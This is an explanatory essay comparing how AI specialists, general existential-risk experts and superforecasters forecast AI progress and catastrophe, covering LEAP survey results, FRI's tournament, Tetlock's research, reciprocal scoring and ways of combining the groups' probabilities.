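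In LEAP, the superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did. LEAP defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. In the earlier tournament, which defined advanced AI differently, the superforecasters' median had been 14 years later than the specialists'.

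### LEAP's forecasts and what happened next

Several LEAP forecasts proved too low within months. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that in 2026 the best AI system would score 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and that the best score would reach 33% by the end of 2030. By the time FRI published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds.

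METR's time horizons provide a broader measure. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In April and May 2026, when the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked people to forecast the longest horizon at that success rate by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

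In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The 27-hour figure is for 50% success, so it can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts, which are for 80%. But if the 80% horizon grew from its May level at the same rate, it would reach nearly 14 hours by the end of the year, about four times what either group predicted. It would also have passed eight hours in the autumn of 2026, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

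AI also reached a major mathematical milestone earlier than most of the panel expected. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), conducted that August and September, experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, came in November 2026.

Panellists who gave low probabilities had stressed that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also doubted that existing kinds of AI could produce the new concepts a solution would need. Those who gave high probabilities had pointed to AI's rapid gains on mathematics benchmarks and to how easy mathematical answers are to check.

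Some of the low forecasts may have reflected the prize rules more than views about AI. At least two years must pass between a solution's publication and the award, and many panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible. If the question resolves only when the prize is awarded, the November 2026 proof can't count before late 2028. Either way, the result is little help in judging which group forecast better, because experts, superforecasters and the public all gave similar probabilities.

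### A correction to one of LEAP's results

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario for AI progress at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported the answers as probabilities. In their much-quoted summary, the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match a "slow" one. A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …*, objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

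With invented numbers, suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened and 10% would choose it even if it didn't. On average, they should expect 26% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10), which is higher than their 20% probability of rapid progress. FRI changed its wording within weeks, and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Nobody knows how many respondents noticed the difference between the expected share and the probability, so the 23% figure is a poor guide to what they believed.

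The post also complained that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, such as AI that can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that respondents were choosing the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower.

### LEAP's question about catastrophe

LEAP asked about AI catastrophe in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, using almost the same definition as the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median forecasts, which depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

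| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two forecasts for 2100 are close to the tournament medians of 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists. Most of the gap between the tournament groups' extinction forecasts remained when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, so their main disagreement was probably not about the speed of AI progress.

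FRI's summary of the wave doesn't give the superforecasters' medians for this question, but it does for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters put the chance of that at 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

LEAP counts any general existential-risk experts who take part as computer scientists, economists, industry professionals or policy researchers, not as a separate group. Its published group results therefore can't show whether people who study existential risk forecast AI better than people who build it.

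## Which kind of expertise deserves more weight?

These groups have only a short record of forecasting AI, so the case for trusting any of them depends largely on what its members know and how well similar people have forecast other things. Superforecasters have the longest forecasting record, most of it from Philip Tetlock's research.

### The superforecasters' record

In the 1980s Tetlock began collecting forecasts of world events from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's debt rising, falling or staying about the same. Over nearly two decades, 284 experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the average expert did about as well as someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.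 The experts did hardly any better on their own specialty than on other subjects.

This counted against specialists, but it didn't show that anyone else could do better. Evidence that others could came from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others from 2011 to 2015. It was one of five teams in a contest set up by a US intelligence research agency, and all five forecast the same geopolitical events, nearly 500 over four years. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, picked out the most accurate 2% each year, and grouped these "superforecasters" into teams. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that the project beat the agency's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, which is very unlikely to happen by luck.

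The evidence is weaker for the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, despite the analysts' access to secret information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found that the claim rested on comparing the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with a prediction market among analysts. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market, so the method of combining forecasts probably accounted for much of the advantage.

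Most of the contest's questions had answers within a year, and they concerned elections, wars and treaties, where a forecaster can look up how often similar things have happened. In Tetlock's earlier study, the experts' accuracy fell close to chance when they forecast about five years ahead. In the 2022 paper that proposed reciprocal scoring for existential risks, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that better forecasting methods might help only with forecasts one to five years ahead, whereas the tournament's questions were about 2100.

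A defender of the superforecasters can reply that nobody else has a record at that range either, and that habits such as starting from base rates and distrusting vivid stories should still help. But those habits don't always lead to low estimates. Samotsvety, a small forecasting team with an excellent contest record, has put the risk from AI far above the tournament superforecasters' median.

### What AI specialists know

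Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the choice depends partly on how fast the world is changing. Superforecasters have been accurate in ordinary times. If AI is moving so quickly that only people at the frontier understand it, deferring to them may be better. The specialists' better forecasts of AI benchmarks support this argument.

The main objection is that a catastrophe also depends on war, politics and institutions. An AI researcher may know what next year's models will be able to do, but have no special insight into whether a government would shut down a dangerous system in time or whether a new weapon would work. A well-read generalist could easily do better on those questions. Specialists might answer that most educated people understand politics passably well from following it all their lives, while few understood AI at all in 2022.

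The risk of AI catastrophe has three parts: the chance that very capable AI arrives, the chance that the AI or its users then try to do enormous harm, and the chance that they succeed. The specialists' better record concerns the first part. But most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts remained when both assumed that AGI would arrive, so skill at forecasting AI progress can't settle the dispute.

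The second part is partly technical, since it depends on what goals an AI acquires in training. But someone can be an AI expert without having studied that problem. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, a central argument of the concerned side in FRI's 2023 study. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

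Field took this as a reason to explain the basic concepts better. Learning about the arguments may make people worried, but worried people also have more reason to read about them, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. FRI's study is a better test because its sceptics spent weeks on the arguments. They barely changed their estimates, so ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain their scepticism, though it may explain why some AI researchers are unconcerned.

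### People who study existential risk

General existential-risk experts can claim to have studied the tournament's question. They think about how a disaster could reach every continent, whether survivors could recover, and how one danger can increase another, as when AI makes it easier to design a virus. People who build language models or forecast elections don't need to think much about any of this.

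Critics reply that people who think extinction is very unlikely rarely choose to spend their careers on it, and that people who work in the field have colleagues and funders who take the danger seriously. This is a fair reason to doubt that agreement among these experts is independent confirmation. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since some of them may have entered the field because they examined the arguments and found them sound.

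The tournament provides some indirect evidence, in that participants who gave a high probability to one catastrophe tended to give high probabilities to the others too. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some people might be too gloomy and others too cheerful, but that the risks might also be linked, for example if advanced AI made both pandemics and nuclear war more likely. He thought it was impossible to tell these explanations apart.

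The tournament's nuclear experts gave a median probability of 0.55% that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.074%. That is a more than sevenfold gap, close to the eightfold gap on AI. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so the nuclear gap can't be due to a technology that is changing too fast for outsiders to follow. Perhaps people who study a danger tend to overrate it, or superforecasters underrate dangers they haven't studied. Either tendency could also account for much of the gap on AI.

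### Did the tournament attract unusual experts?

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists have worried about AI for longer than most people, so the experts may have been more concerned about it than others in their professions. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. That difference could reflect knowledge, prior conviction, or both.

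Volunteering for a four-month forecasting contest was also a stranger choice for an academic than for someone who forecasts as a hobby, so the experts who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Only 39 of the 80 experts finished all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. The counts come from *Deep Analysis*, an AI-generated comparison of two versions of FRI's paper, and they match the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

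Karger considered the dropouts a serious problem for measuring whether people changed their minds, but not for the groups' overall forecasts. The sample sizes partly support this view, since FRI's median for AI extinction uses answers from 29 of the 32 AI specialists and so probably includes many who left early. No one knows what the dropouts might have concluded after more discussion. The specialists' median fell from 6% in their first private forecasts to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger was reluctant to read much into the specialists' decline, which could have come from the news as easily as from persuasion.

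He also argued that selection could have worked in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them, and three superforecasters turned down his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and would rather do something else. If such cases were common, the tournament's experts were less worried than is typical for experts, and its superforecasters were more worried than is typical for superforecasters. The true gap between the groups would be wider than the one FRI measured.

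Larger surveys of AI researchers help test whether FRI's recruitment produced the specialists' high estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, invite people who have published at leading AI conferences, so their surveys start from a defined population. In 2022 they asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and it was the same in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

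These researchers did not come from effective altruist networks, yet their median was a little higher than the tournament specialists' 3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey question had no deadline and covered loss of control as well as death. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to respond, and about five in six of those invited in 2022 didn't respond. Still, the surveys make it unlikely that the meetup-goers alone explain why the tournament's AI specialists were so much more worried than its superforecasters.

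### Does reciprocal scoring identify better judges?

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts, seems at first to support the low estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The best-scoring experts also tended to give much lower estimates than other experts.

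There is some evidence that the method encourages careful thought. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment in which he and his colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. All three groups forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. One group got no reward for accuracy, another earned money for being close to the truth, and the third for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group.

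That experiment tested whether the reward improves forecasts, not whether the highest scorers have the best beliefs about extinction. Their low estimates also have a simpler explanation. Many superforecasters know one another and share an online forum, so they have a good idea of what other superforecasters will say. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. A participant who believes the risk is 0.3% and guesses that superforecasters agree will score well, while one who believes it is 20% and guesses the same will score badly. Karger and colleagues report that the strongest proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which would have lost them points whether or not they were right about AI.

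### How the format changes the answer

FRI's survey of the public suggests that every group's estimates may depend heavily on how the question is asked. Several hundred people, recruited online, gave median probabilities of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. FRI then asked the same people to answer in odds and gave them a list of rare events for comparison, such as dying from a lightning strike. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes.

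Neither set of answers is clearly better. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, without a particular number in mind. At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried the comparison list on superforecasters or experts. If it lowered their estimates by even a factor of ten, the change would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates.

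The tournament may also have influenced its participants by showing them earlier estimates. The background material on AI risk listed seven, four of them exactly 5%. One participant who put the risk at 22% suspected that others had treated the listed figures as the most pessimistic respectable answer and hesitated to go higher. Reviewers for the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, also asked about anchoring, according to *Deep Analysis*. The list may have pulled the specialists towards 5%, but it can't have affected everyone equally, because the superforecasters saw it too and still ended up at 0.38%.

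The reviewers questioned whether FRI had chosen suitable experts and criticised its confidence intervals for failing to capture the real uncertainty. FRI did not add the statistical tests they wanted to the 2025 journal version. In that version, Karger and his co-authors now thought it might have been a mistake to let participants see who was making each argument, because people find it easier to change their minds when they haven't publicly committed to a position.

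### How far should anyone defer?

Scott Alexander, who was worried about AI, was uncomfortable with the tournament's results. In his 2023 review, he asked whether he could justifiably disagree with a carefully run poll of experts and superforecasters. He was inclined to, partly because he had already heard and rejected the sceptics' arguments. As a compromise, he considered acting on the group's forecast while keeping a separate private estimate, since the same opinions would be counted repeatedly if everyone reported a figure already adjusted towards everyone else's.

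Peter McCluskey, who took part, accepted that the superforecasters' low forecasts were evidence for scepticism but didn't know how far to move towards them. He had seen little sign that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know, and wondered whether the few changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind". A more sceptical participant complained that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. Both judged the other side partly by whether it accepted arguments they found convincing, so their verdicts give an outsider little independent evidence.

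Someone who can't decide between the groups might combine their forecasts. The plain average of 3% and 0.38% is 1.7%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 3% is odds of 0.0309 (3 divided by 97), and 0.38% is odds of 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.1%.

The plain average makes sense if one group is right and there is an even chance that it is either of them. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are making rough estimates from similar evidence and are wrong by some multiple. Changing the weights matters about as much as changing the method:

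| Weight on AI specialists | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 75% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Every figure in the table is an average of the two forecasts, so it lies between them. Karger warned Rodriguez and Harris that the true risk may lie outside that range. It could be far below both medians if people are bad at distinguishing 1% from one in a million, or above both if the most worried experts did not take part.

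Two well-informed groups can both give estimates that are too high, or both too low. Suppose, with invented starting points, that both groups began at 10% and each found separate evidence that lowered its estimate, one to 3% and the other to 0.38%. Someone with all the evidence would estimate about 0.1%, lower than either group. This calculation multiplies the two groups' odds and divides by the starting odds. If both groups had instead begun at 0.1% and reached the same 3% and 0.38% by finding separate reasons for concern, the combined estimate would be about 10.5%. The real groups shared much of their evidence, so neither result is a serious estimate of the risk.

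Karger advised testing a decision with both 0.3% and 3% before choosing which group to trust. If the decision stays the same, the choice doesn't matter. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, many of his results depended on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'.
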